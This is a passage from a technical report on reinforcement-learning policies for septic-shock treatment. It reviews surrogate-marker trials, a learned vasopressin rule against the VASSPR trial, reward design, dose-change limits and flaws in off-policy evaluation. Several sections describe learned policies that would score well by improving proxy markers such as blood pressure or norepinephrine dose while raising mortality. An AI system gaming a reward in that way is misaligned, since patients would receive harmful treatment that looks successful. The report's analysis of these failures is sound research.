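The marker may lie off the causal path, so that changing it does not affect the disease, as happened with lactate. *A Controlled Clinical Trial of Dichloroacetate for Treatment of Lactic Acidosis in Adults* (Stacpoole, Wright and colleagues, 1992) tested a drug that speeds up the body's removal of lactate. Among 252 patients, lactate fell by at least a fifth in 66% of those on the drug and 36% of those on placebo, but survival was no better. A policy rewarded for lowering lactate would have learned to give this drug.

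A treatment may also affect survival by a path that bypasses the marker, as drug 2 does in the table. If the harm by that path outweighs the benefit of improving the marker, survival falls while the marker improves, even when the marker is a real cause of recovery.

A marker may also reflect only how ill the patient was. Patients on high doses of norepinephrine die more often, largely because the sickest patients need the most. A nurse can lower the dose at once by turning down the pump, which improves the marker but does not make the patient less ill.

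### A drug that raised blood pressure and mortality

The clearest warning from septic shock is 546C88, a drug that blocks the enzymes that make nitric oxide. Researchers believed that patients with septic shock produce too much nitric oxide, which widens blood vessels, so blocking its production seemed a direct way to restore blood pressure.

The early results were good. *Cardiovascular effects of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor* (Watson, Grover and colleagues, 2004) describes a placebo-controlled trial in 312 patients at 48 intensive care units. The trial's main outcome, resolution of shock at 72 hours, is itself a surrogate. *Administration of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor NG-methyl-L-arginine hydrochloride* (Bakker, Grover and colleagues, 2004) concludes from the same trial that the drug can promote the resolution of shock. According to the review *Pressor Response to Noradrenaline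 in the Setting of Septic Shock*, drugs of this type also cut the need for norepinephrine by 40%.

The next trial, *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor 546C88* (2004), measured survival. Crespo López, Lorente, Steingrub and other investigators gave the drug or a placebo to 797 patients who had been in septic shock for less than 24 hours, across 124 intensive care units. According to the review *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock*, the trial stopped early because 59% of patients on the drug had died by day 28, against 49% on placebo. That is about one extra death for every ten patients treated.

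The causes of death suggest what went wrong. Crespo López and colleagues found a higher proportion of cardiovascular deaths in the treated group and fewer deaths from multiple organ failure. Drugs of this type raise blood pressure but lower cardiac output, the volume of blood the heart pumps per minute. Both can happen together because pressure depends on flow and resistance:

MAP − CVP = cardiac output × vascular resistance

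Suppose a patient has a mean arterial pressure (MAP) of 60 mmHg, a central venous pressure (CVP) of 10 mmHg and a cardiac output of 8 litres a minute, which makes the vascular resistance 6.25. If a drug raises the resistance to 10 and the output falls to 6, the MAP rises to 70. The MAP on the monitor has reached the target, but a quarter less blood is flowing to the organs.

Norepinephrine also narrows blood vessels, so a learned policy could make the same mistake with it. Timing and dose may also have affected the outcome, and *Bench to bedside review* notes that questions about dose and blood-pressure management sustained interest in the approach. But judging 546C88 by blood pressure or norepinephrine dose would have favored the treatment with the higher mortality.

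### How high a blood pressure to aim for

Other trials have used ordinary vasopressors and changed only the blood pressure that staff aim for. *High versus Low Blood-Pressure Target in Patients with Septic Shock* (Asfar, Meziani and colleagues, 2014) reported a trial of 776 patients in France. Staff aimed for a mean pressure of 80 to 85 mmHg in one group and 65 to 70 mmHg in the other. By day 28, 36.6% of the high-target group and 34.0% of the low-target group had died, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The higher target led to more new cases of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. However, among patients with long-standing high blood pressure, fewer needed kidney replacement therapy with the higher target.

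The 65 trial, which Lamontagne, Richards-Belle and colleagues published in 2020, tested a lower target. It randomised about 2,600 patients aged 65 or older whose blood vessels had widened, many because of sepsis, to either a target of 60 to 65 mmHg or usual care. Part of the reason for the study, according to Critical Care Reviews' *65 trial*, was that staff routinely kept patients well above the recommended 65. Mortality at 90 days was 41.0% with the lower target and 43.8% with usual care. The difference was not statistically significant, but the lower target reduced exposure to vasopressors without any sign of increasing deaths.

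These trials suggest that the benefit of raising blood pressure levels off somewhere in the 60s (mmHg) for most patients. Blood pressure is still a useful marker, because very low pressure kills. But a reward that keeps rising with every extra mmHg would favor policies that give more drug without improving survival.

### Tight control of blood sugar

Blood sugar is an example of a promising marker that failed in a larger trial. Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar, and those with the highest levels die more often. *Intensive Insulin Therapy in Critically Ill Patients* (van den Berghe, Wouters and colleagues, 2001) reported a trial of 1,548 patients in one surgical intensive care unit. Keeping blood sugar between 80 and 110 mg/dl with insulin reduced deaths in intensive care from 8.0% to 4.6%.

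Eight years later, *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (the NICE-SUGAR trial) tested nearly the same target, 81 to 108 mg/dl, against a limit of 180 or less. It enrolled 6,104 patients at many hospitals. Within 90 days, 27.5% of patients under tight control had died, compared with 24.9% under the looser limit, and this time the difference was statistically significant. Blood sugar fell dangerously low in 6.8% of the tightly controlled patients and 0.5% of the others.

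The two trials differed in their patients, feeding practices and the level of sugar allowed in the comparison group, so the second does not prove the first wrong. But it does show that a marker's usefulness can depend on how well staff can hit the target. Tight control improved average blood sugar, but the average did not reflect the low readings. A policy rewarded for a marker's average could likewise improve it while producing more extreme values, so it would be sensible to add a limit on those values.

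### Lactate, capillary refill and care guided by a marker

Lactate-guided treatment has also been followed by lower mortality. *Early Lactate-Guided Therapy in Intensive Care Unit Patients* (Jansen, van Bommel and colleagues, 2010) randomised 348 patients with raised lactate. For eight hours, one group's doctors tried to lower lactate by at least 20% every two hours, while the other group's doctors did not see the lactate results. Hospital mortality was 33.9% with lactate guidance and 43.5% without it. The difference just missed statistical significance, but became significant after adjustment for the patients' initial condition.

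Lactate fell about equally in both groups, so the benefit did not depend on a larger fall. Patients in the lactate group received more fluids and more drugs that widen blood vessels, so measuring lactate seems to have helped by prompting doctors to act. A program that scored the two groups by their change in lactate would have found no difference between them. A marker can therefore be a good input to a policy, for identifying when a patient needs attention, and still be a poor reward.

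In 2019, the ANDROMEDA-SHOCK trial by Hernández, Ospina-Tascón and colleagues compared lactate with a simpler measurement, capillary refill time, which is the number of seconds colour takes to return to a fingertip after someone presses it. The trial randomised 424 patients with septic shock to eight hours of treatment guided by one marker or the other. Staff checked capillary refill every 30 minutes and lactate every two hours. Mortality at 28 days was 34.9% with capillary refill and 43.4% with lactate, but the 95% confidence interval for the hazard ratio (0.55 to 1.02) narrowly included no difference.

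Lactate can stay high after blood flow has recovered, partly because the liver clears it slowly. Doctors who treat until lactate is normal may give fluid the patient no longer needs, and the lactate group did receive more fluid. A policy rewarded for lowering lactate could learn to do the same.

A follow-up trial published in 2025, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, compared care built around capillary refill with usual care in 1,467 patients. The investigators compared pairs of patients first on death, then on how long they needed organ support, then on time in hospital. Patients in the capillary-refill group had the better outcome 1.16 times as often as they had the worse one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.33). Mortality was almost identical in the two groups, and shorter organ support accounted for most of the difference. This is probably the best evidence for a marker in septic shock, but the trial tested a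 whole protocol of examinations and treatments, so the benefit can't be attributed to the marker alone.

### A learned rule for starting vasopressin

No trial resembles the advice of most learned sepsis policies. Policies for vasopressin come closest to having a comparable trial. Clinicians add this second vasopressor at a fixed dose when norepinephrine is not enough, so the main decision is whether and when to start it.

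Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, used reinforcement learning to find a rule for deciding each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. They trained it on 3,608 patients in septic shock who were already receiving norepinephrine at five California hospitals. They checked it on 628 more patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 others.

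The reward combined death in hospital, changes in lactate, mean arterial pressure, SOFA and the norepinephrine dose. In the 227 outside hospitals, following the rule would have meant treating far more patients than clinicians did. The figures for dose, lactate and SOFA are medians at the start of treatment.

| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
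| Norepinephrine dose, micrograms per kilogram per minute | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Lactate, mmol/L | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |

When clinicians' decisions agreed with the rule, the adjusted odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91), and the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy were 53% lower. Kalimouttou and colleagues also tested for associations that would have signalled a flaw, such as one between agreement and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered time block, and found none.

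These are still associations in old records, and an unrecorded factor linked to both agreement and death by a ratio of 1.46 could explain the mortality result. The CHEST Physician headline *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* presents the association as an effect. In the article, intensive-care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show that reinforcement learning is better than clinicians at such decisions.

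The reward is also a reason for doubt, because three of its four markers can improve as a direct result of starting vasopressin, whether or not the patient benefits. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, which lets staff reduce norepinephrine. If norepinephrine falls from 0.12 to 0.09, the SOFA score also drops by a point, because the original score counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin. 546C88 would have scored well on blood pressure and norepinephrine dose because it had the same direct effects on them.

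The reward also includes death, and the team estimated that the rule did better on that component too. But the mortality result depended on design choices. It was no longer statistically significant when they weighted all five components equally or used two-hour steps. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 moved the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval that included 1 (no effect).

Patients can also do better when doctors follow a quite different rule. In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, de Nadal (2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol started vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.25 and withheld it below that dose. Hospital mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. Starting at a lower norepinephrine dose, such as the learned rule's median of 0.20, violated the protocol, and in a small subgroup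 early starts were associated with more atrial fibrillation. The two rules differ in more than the dose, so both could be right about some patients, but lower mortality among patients treated according to a rule is weak evidence for that particular rule.

### The VASSPR trial

A randomised trial of early vasopressin was already under way when the learned rule appeared. Peltan, Groat and colleagues (2025) describe the trial, known as VASSPR, in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*. Thirteen hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternated between two strategies. One recommended vasopressin when the total dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and the other when it reached 0.4. Hospitals were randomly assigned a starting strategy and switched every month.

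The hospitals built the current threshold into their standard electronic orders, and nurses started the drug when a patient reached it. Pop-up alerts reminded doctors who had not ordered the drug. Doctors could ignore the recommendation for any patient, so the trial measured the effect of advice. A learned rule would also be given to doctors as advice.

The results appeared in October 2026 and covered 3,959 patients. HealthDay (2026) gives these figures, of which the first two rows concern the patients whose treatment was most likely to differ between strategies:

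| | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who received vasopressin | 68.0% | 42.7% |
| Median of the highest vasopressor dose before vasopressin | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Deaths by day 28 | 31.8% | 33.0% |

(HealthDay's summary leaves unclear whether the mortality figures cover the same patients or all 3,959.)

The lower threshold did not significantly reduce mortality. According to Europa Press, time in hospital and other measures of recovery were also similar, and cardiogenic shock, in which the heart fails to pump enough blood, was slightly more common when vasopressin was started early. Peltan told the agency that nobody doubted vasopressin can raise blood pressure, and that the question was when to add it.

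The trial lowered the median starting dose from 0.34 to 0.14, about as large a change as the learned rule's proposed reduction from 0.37 to 0.20. If starting vasopressin at a lower dose would save many lives, VASSPR had a fair chance of showing it. Peltan and colleagues planned for about 2,050 patients, enough to detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points, and enrolled nearly twice as many.

A smaller benefit remains possible. If the mortality figures cover all patients, divided about evenly, the 95% interval from sampling error alone runs from roughly four percentage points fewer deaths to two points more. An odds ratio of 0.81 would lower mortality from 33% to about 28.5%, a 4.5-point drop that falls just outside that range. But the lower threshold put only about 25 more patients in every 100 on vasopressin. If the drug reduced mortality by 4.5 points in those patients and did nothing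 for the rest, mortality in the whole group would fall by about 1.1 points, close to the 1.2-point difference in the trial, though chance could produce that difference just as easily.

The kidney results are similarly inconclusive. The learned rule was associated with much less kidney replacement therapy, but the median number of days without it was the same under both VASSPR strategies. When most patients never need the therapy, the median is the maximum in both groups and cannot show a benefit for the minority who do.

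VASSPR also did not test the individualised rule, which used the time since shock began, SOFA and lactate as well as the norepinephrine dose. At least a quarter of the rule's vasopressin starts came at norepinephrine doses of 0.08 or lower and at least a quarter at 0.45 or higher, so it would often start vasopressin before the trial's lower threshold or after its higher one. If early vasopressin helps some patients and harms others, a fixed threshold could show no average effect, while a rule that started it early only in the patients it helps could save lives.

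No one has shown that the learned rule can identify the right patients for early vasopressin. After VASSPR, the case for the rule rests mainly on this ability, which has less evidence than the rest of the case. Kalimouttou and colleagues compared the rule with three simple ones, including one that waited until norepinephrine exceeded 0.7, but none of the three started vasopressin at a low norepinephrine dose. Their study therefore cannot separate the value of individual advice from the value of starting early. A trial could do so by randomising patients to the learned rule or to a fixed threshold that leads to about the same amount of vasopressin use.

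### Before rewarding a marker

A designer can check a reward against completed trials. The survival and death rewards in the model of Raghu and colleagues differ by 30 points, so the ten extra deaths per hundred patients on 546C88 would lower the average return by 3 points, ignoring discounting. If rewards for blood pressure and a lower norepinephrine dose added more than 3 points over a stay, the drug would score higher than placebo. An extra 0.17 points at each of the 18 decisions in a full 72-hour record would be enough. A reward that fails this check needs smaller marker weights or different markers.

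A marker is also a poor choice if the policy's own treatments can change it without changing the illness. Norepinephrine dose is especially poor because the policy sets it or, in the vasopressin study, replaces norepinephrine with another drug. SOFA's circulation points have the same problem. Capillary refill is harder to improve artificially, but the standard research databases rarely record it in a usable form, so most designers can't choose it.

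If a marker passes, the reward must still match the trial results. For blood pressure, it should include a penalty below about 65 mmHg and no further reward above that level, perhaps with a different threshold for patients with long-standing high blood pressure. For blood sugar, it should have a wide acceptable range and a heavy penalty for very low values.

The designer should then retrain the policy with each marker removed in turn. If the vasopressin rule still started the drug at around 0.20 when trained on survival alone, its advice would not depend on the markers that vasopressin improves directly. If the threshold rose to 0.35, the markers would explain most of the difference from clinicians, and doctors would need trial evidence that improving those markers with vasopressin helps patients.

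## Testing a constrained policy on patient records

Once a policy has a dose-change limit and a reward, a designer needs to know whether its recommendations stay within the limit and whether patients would do better by following them. The designer can use old records to check much of the policy's compliance with the limit, but these records are weak evidence about whether patients would do better, and some popular ways of using them favour policies that treat too little.

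### Counting broken limits

A violation rate can be the share of decisions that break a constraint or the share of patients with at least one violation. As with the risk budget, the share of patients depends on whether jumps cluster in a few patients. For example, if every patient has 17 dose changes and 1% of all changes are large jumps, 17% of patients have a jump when nobody has more than one. If each affected patient has ten jumps, the share is only 1.7%.

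If jumps occur independently with probability p at each of n changes, the share of patients with at least one jump is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 16% here. Hourly decisions would give 71 changes in 72 hours, so the same 1% rate per change would affect 51% of patients. Counting jumps per patient-day would allow a fairer comparison of policies with different time steps.

Patients who never receive the drug also lower the overall rate of large jumps. Only 18% of the 54,551 stays in Chun's data included a vasopressor. If 1% of all stays had a large jump, and all of those stays included the drug, the rate among stays with the drug would be 5.6%.

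Limiting vasopressor jumps can move a problem to another treatment, and a count of those jumps can miss it. Gottesman and colleagues trained a program that could decide only when to intubate (put a breathing tube into the windpipe). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it had no other way to help patients who needed more care. The overuse of ventilation disappeared when the program could also choose fluids and vasopressors. A policy that cannot raise the vasopressor dose quickly might likewise give more fluid, so its fluid doses need checking too.

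### States the policy would have produced

The usual way to count violations is to run the policy on recorded patient states. But those states came about under the clinicians' doses.

In an invented example, a patient has a blood pressure of 58 at 08:00. The policy recommends no vasopressor, but the clinician gives a dose of 0.135, and the pressure is 66 by noon. The policy then recommends no vasopressor again, so the count includes no jump. Without the drug, the pressure at noon might have been 48, and the policy might have recommended 0.786.

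A test on records can therefore miss the dose jumps of a policy that undertreats, because clinicians prevented the emergencies it would have caused. With a working mask, the number of jumps is zero in any state, but a patient at 48 would get a dose of at most 0.27 under the York limit. The records do not show how often the policy would bring patients to that state. A simulator can estimate this, but only as well as it predicts the effects of doses that clinicians seldom gave.

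### Importance sampling

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how a new policy would perform from data collected under another one. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to patients whose treatment the new policy would have been likely to choose:

estimated value = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

Here R is a patient's return and N is the number of patients. A patient's weight w is the product, over all decisions, of the new policy's probability of choosing the recorded treatment divided by the clinicians' probability of choosing it. With enough data and correct probabilities, the estimate is right on average.

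Most learned policies recommend a single treatment in each state, so one disagreement with the recorded treatment makes a patient's weight zero. The table shows how quickly this reduces the number of patients with nonzero weight in the York test set of 2,160, assuming ten decisions per patient.

| Chance that the clinician's choice matches | Chance of ten matches | Expected number of matching patients |
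|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 753 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 61 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 20% | 0.00001% | 0.0002 |

The policies that Shirali and colleagues trained matched clinicians in only 10% to 22% of decisions.

In the 50% row, each matching patient has a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. With a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, two matching survivors give an estimated survival of 95%. If only one of them had survived, the estimate would be 47%. Three matching survivors would give an impossible 142%. Weighted importance sampling avoids impossible values by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N. This introduces some bias, and the estimate still depends on two or three patients.

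Much the same thing happens with real records. Of the 3,855 test patients in Gottesman and colleagues' study, an average of only 25 had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. Those patients were also unusual, with stays averaging 3.7 four-hour windows, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

The bias can favour withholding treatment. One weighted method ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, including the clinicians'. The only patients whose care matched that policy had received neither treatment, and they were less ill to begin with.

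A dose-change limit can make this kind of evaluation easier if it brings the policy closer to what clinicians do, because more patients then match the policy and the estimate becomes steadier. But the constrained and unconstrained policies then match different patients, so the difference between their estimated values may partly reflect differences between those patients. Gottesman and colleagues suggest evaluating policies that give several treatments some probability, which leaves more patients with a non-zero weight. A designer could spread the probability over the doses the limit permits, but the result would apply to that policy, not to one that always picks the top-ranked dose.

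Matching is even harder when decisions are hourly. Chun's data contain about 103 decisions per stay. If every stay had that length, a policy that agreed with clinicians on 90% of decisions would match every decision in about one stay in the whole database.

### Fitted Q-evaluation and simulated patients

Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't need whole stays to match. It learns the value of a fixed policy with the same kind of update as Q-learning, but its target uses the action the policy would take next instead of the best action:

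target = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

The action π(s′) has to be the dose the patient would receive after any mask or filter is applied. In the earlier masking example, evaluating the policy without its mask would give waiting a value of 11.88 instead of 7.43.

Fitted Q-evaluation can combine a decision from one patient with a later decision from another. But its network must estimate the value of treatments that clinicians rarely gave in a particular state, and each estimate affects the values of earlier decisions. Chun applied both fitted Q-evaluation and weighted importance sampling to three vasopressor policies. The estimates varied substantially, and the policies' confidence intervals overlapped.

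Model-based evaluation instead builds a simulator from the records and runs the policy in it, as Jia did for the York values. These estimates vary less but can be far too high. Gottesman and colleagues used rewards of +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.95. The clinicians' policy had a value of about 30, and a policy with no deaths and stays of the usual length would have had a value of about 50. The model-based estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require no deaths and stays roughly half as long.

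The 78% reduction in estimated mortality that Yan and colleagues report for their guarded policy also comes from a simulator. In the trial of lactate-guided care, one of the more favourable trials of marker-guided treatment, mortality was 22% lower. A reduction more than three times as large, from changing only fluids and vasopressors, is more likely to be an error in the model than a real benefit.

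*EHR-MPC* (2026), a study that plans sepsis treatment in a simulator, argues that neither importance sampling nor simulation is enough alone, and that agreement between them is stronger evidence than either. That seems right for errors that affect only one method, but agreement is less reassuring when both start from the same flawed records.

### Mortality and the gap between doses

The simplest evaluation plots mortality against the gap between the dose a policy recommends and the dose the patient received. If mortality is lowest where the gap is zero, researchers count this in the policy's favour. The AI Clinician and both York policies passed this check. The 2022 editorial *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* cites a similar finding, that patients who received close to the volume a fluid algorithm recommended had the lowest mortality.

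An invented example shows how a useless policy can pass a test on patient records. Of 200 patients, 100 are mildly ill, and 10% of them die. The other 100 are severely ill, and 40% of them die. The dose has no effect on survival, and the policy recommends a low dose for everyone.

| | Mildly ill | Severely ill | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the low dose, as recommended | 80 | 20 | 16 of 100 |
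| Received a high dose | 20 | 80 | 34 of 100 |

Patients whose treatment matched the policy died less than half as often as other patients, but only because clinicians gave most of the severely ill patients the high dose.

Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern in real records. They drew the plot for their learned policy, random treatment and no treatment. All three had the same U shape, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. The uneven dose levels contribute to this, because the medians of the lower levels are so close to zero on the plot's scale that recommending 0.04 or 0.135 looks almost the same as recommending no drug.

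Fang and colleagues' survivor-ranking measure develops the same idea. It ranks patients by how closely their doses matched the policy's, and a policy scores better when survivors rank nearer the top. If their constrained policy really never recommended more than 0.11, the vasopressor ranking roughly orders patients by the dose they received, lowest first. Less ill patients would then rank higher whether or not the policy helped anyone. A tight dose limit can therefore improve both measures just by keeping recommended doses low.

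Adjusting for severity helps only to the extent that the records capture it. An easy extra check is to score no treatment and random treatment on the same measure, and to disregard any result that either can match. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, criticise the field for omitting such baselines and using inconsistent evaluation metrics, drawing on a case study of more than 17,000 evaluation experiments.

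### Treatment paired with the wrong moment

All of these methods assume that the state comes before the treatment. In *Off by a beat* (2026), Shengpu Tang and three colleagues found that data preparation in most sepsis studies breaks this assumption. Emory University, where Tang works, reports the main results.

Researchers divide each stay into time windows and pair the patient's measurements in a window with the treatment given in it. But the measurements can't be fully summarized until the window ends, after the treatment has started. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls to 52 at 09:00, a nurse raises norepinephrine to 0.27, and the pressure recovers to 70 by noon. The average for the window might be 63. The program then learns from a record in which the doctor appears to have responded to a pressure of 63 with a dose of 0.27, although the drug had helped to produce that average.

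Tang and colleagues found the error in 80% of the papers they examined, including their own earlier work. In their simulations, based on clinical data, policies trained with the error recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. The policy learned with the error did not change mortality, whereas the one learned without it reduced mortality by 8–10%. (Emory does not specify whether this reduction is relative or in percentage points.) If the test data contain the same error, the evaluation looks good and does not reveal the problem.

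Shifting the treatments back by one step pairs the summary for 08:00 to noon with the treatment from noon to 16:00, so the summary no longer includes information from after the treatment began. But if blood pressure drops at 13:00 and the nurse raises the dose, the summary contains no reason for the increase. This problem is smaller than the original one, and shorter windows reduce it further.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, a 2026 study that ran a simulated trial, raises a related objection to fixed windows. Doctors make decisions at irregular times, but models trained on a regular schedule may be optimal only for that schedule. Evaluating them on data resampled in the same way cannot detect this weakness. The study warns that falsely optimistic results could lead researchers to start a clinical trial too early.

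### What misalignment does to a dose limit

Limiting dose changes requires knowing the previous dose, so designers add vasopressor doses to the state. If the doses are indexed incorrectly, the state contains the dose the policy is supposed to choose. For example, if a patient received no vasopressor until 08:00 and a dose of 0.786 in the next window, the state at 08:00 should contain 0, but the wrong index would put 0.786 there.

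| | Dose in the state | Dose to be chosen | Recorded change | Doses within the York limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0 | 0.04 to 0.786 |
| Aligned | 0 | 0.786 | 0.786 | 0 to 0.27 |

In the misaligned version, the limit permits the jump and forbids leaving the patient without the drug. If researchers measure every change from the dose in the state, clinicians appear never to have changed a dose. A policy penalised for moving away from that dose learns to copy it, so its agreement with clinicians looks excellent. At the bedside, only the previous dose is available, so the policy would keep the patient on it. That would satisfy any dose-change limit, even when a deteriorating patient needed a different dose.

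The evaluation also fails. If the state already contains the clinician's dose, a model of clinician behaviour predicts that dose with a probability near 1. For vasopressors alone, every patient whose doses all match the policy's then has a weight of about 1, and everyone else has a weight of 0. Weighted importance sampling then gives little more than the survival rate among the matching patients, which is the same flaw as in the dose-gap plot.

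Leaving the dose out of the state doesn't fully solve this, because the SOFA score is partly based on it. A misaligned SOFA score with 4 points for circulation can reveal that the patient received more than 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine in the same window for which the policy is choosing a dose.

With the correct index, the state contains the previous dose. That dose should be the rate at the end of the window, but the sepsis data usually record the highest rate in the window. If the highest rate is used, a patient who peaked at 0.45 at 09:00 and was down to 0.1 by noon would get a limit measured from 0.45 rather than 0.1.

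### Information the records leave out

Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out what a dataset must keep for an evaluation to be possible. They consider a single decision, with data that merge different patient histories into one record. For each history and treatment, they compute the ratio of the new policy's probability of choosing the treatment to the clinicians' probability. The data determine the new policy's value for every possible pattern of outcomes only if this ratio is the same for all the histories merged into each record.

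If a policy limits dose changes, data that omit the previous dose usually fail this condition. Suppose that, among patients with identical readings, half were previously on a dose of 0.27 and half on no drug. The limited policy gives 0.786 to the first group and 0.135 to the second. Clinicians gave these two doses equally often in both groups, and half of the patients given each dose survived.

If a dose of 0.786 saves everyone already on 0.27 and kills everyone else, while 0.135 does the opposite, the limited policy saves every patient. If the effects are reversed, it saves nobody. The merged records are the same in both cases, so adding more patients would not show which is true. Real effects would be far less extreme, but the data alone cannot rule out either case.

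One modest remedy, used by Lee and colleagues, is to add a label with a limited number of categories to each merged record. In 24 tests on data from a recommendation system, labels with up to 64 categories cut the remaining uncertainty by a median of 93%. For a dose limit, the natural label is the previous dose level, which has five categories.

Other gaps are harder to fill because nobody recorded the information. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) gives comfort care as an example. When doctors and families decide to stop life-prolonging treatment, staff withdraw the vasopressor from a patient who is getting worse. The records show a falling dose and rising lactate, with no label for the decision. A policy that imitates these records can learn to lower the dose as lactate rises.

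Such withdrawals may also distort the standard for gradual dosing. Stopping a dose of 0.786 counts as a large jump, so some of the 57 York patients who had large jumps under clinicians may have been receiving comfort care. A policy should not be allowed more large jumps because of these patients.

The study's abstract, listed for the November 2026 meeting of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), argues that prediction error and fitted Q-evaluation cannot detect this behaviour. The study audits policies with counterfactual cases instead. A designer can run a simple version by raising lactate from 2 to 6 in a patient's record, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking that the recommended dose does not fall. Changing only the previous dose similarly tests whether the policy takes it into account.

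Unrecorded treatments can change the ranking of policies too. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) used MIMIC-III data to compare always giving intravenous fluid with never giving it. The policy values reflect SOFA scores, so lower values are better.

| Estimator | Always give fluid | Never give fluid |
|---|---|---|
| DRL | 66.3 (63.8 to 68.8) | 67.2 (62.4 to 71.9) |
| LURE, which allows for hidden actions | 62.1 (60.2 to 64.0) | 68.6 (67.0 to 70.2) |

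The first estimator shows no clear difference, while the second clearly favours fluid. Neither rule is good medicine. Both rows use the same patients, so the conclusion depends on what the researcher assumes about the missing treatments.

Researchers can check covariate balance for the characteristics in the records. After weighting, patients who received different treatments should be similar in age, blood pressure, lactate and other recorded measures. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) tested shorter sequences of decisions on sepsis data. Shortening the sequences never worsened balance, and it improved balance at eight steps in one dataset and at five in another that covered only fluids. Offering fewer treatments also improved balance. A designer could therefore evaluate a dose-limited policy over a day or so before trusting an estimate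 for the whole stay. However, good balance on recorded characteristics doesn't rule out differences in unrecorded factors, such as a doctor's impression of the patient, and Nguyen and colleagues consider the assumption that no such factors exist rarely true.

This problem also occurs outside sepsis. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated offline reinforcement learning for anti-clotting drugs in a registry of 129,000 stroke patients and concluded that the apparent improvement was due to confounding.

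### Moving to another hospital

A hard dose limit works the same way at any hospital, provided the system reads the current dose and its units correctly. The violation rate of a policy trained with a penalty may change from one hospital to another, because patients and charting habits differ.

The clinicians' rate is not a fixed standard either. In studies cited by *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry*, staff withdrew life-sustaining treatment from between 0% and 84% of the patients who died in intensive care. Hospitals that withdraw treatment more often will have more abrupt dose drops in their records, even if their nurses titrate just as gradually.

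Testing on records from elsewhere is still worthwhile. When Tan and colleagues moved their policies from Boston data to Amsterdam data, the ranking stayed the same but the effects shrank. The learned vasopressin rule kept its association with lower mortality in 227 outside hospitals. These results make it less likely that a policy has only fitted one hospital's habits, but they don't rule out a bias that hospitals share, since doctors everywhere tend to give more vasopressor to sicker patients. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, which used data from several centres, still lists differences in local practice as a limitation. It adds that conservative Q-learning cannot remove the bias from how doctors select patients for treatment.

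### Silent-mode and prospective tests

The natural next step for a dose limit is a silent-mode test, in which the system runs on current patients but nobody treating them sees its recommendations. The system must work with late lactate results, missing readings and the current dose on the pump, and it cannot use future measurements. The test would therefore expose a misaligned index and several of the data faults in the York hazard analysis, such as a mix-up of units or another patient's test results.

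A silent test can also estimate how many recommendations doctors would have to reject. Even if no violations occur in 300 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1% of patients, the usual 95% upper bound. And because clinicians still choose every dose, patients never enter the states that the policy's own treatment would have produced.

Only a prospective test in which the policy's advice can change treatment reaches those states. The published results for the York policies, the retrained AI Clinician, OGSRL and the vasopressin rule come from records or simulators. The 2022 editorial described the fluid algorithm's clinical value as limited for the same reason, and the glucocorticoid study calls its policy hypothesis-generating. Neither VASSPR nor the trials of automatic norepinephrine pumps tested a policy learned from patient records.

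Nguyen and colleagues want prospective evaluation with safety-focused endpoints before such tools guide treatment. For a dose-limited policy, the endpoints could include episodes of very low or very high blood pressure, heart rhythm disturbances, blocked recommendations, and how long a patient waits for a needed dose increase. Some of these would show harm within hours.

Detecting an effect on survival takes a much larger trial. If 30% of patients die under usual care, detecting a fall to 28% takes about 8,100 patients in each group (5% significance, 80% power). Detecting a fall to 25% takes about 1,250 in each group. A trial that only compared the policy with usual care would not show the effect of the limit. To measure that, researchers would have to choose two limits, one tighter than the other, that clinicians considered safe, and then randomise patients between versions of the same policy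 that used them.
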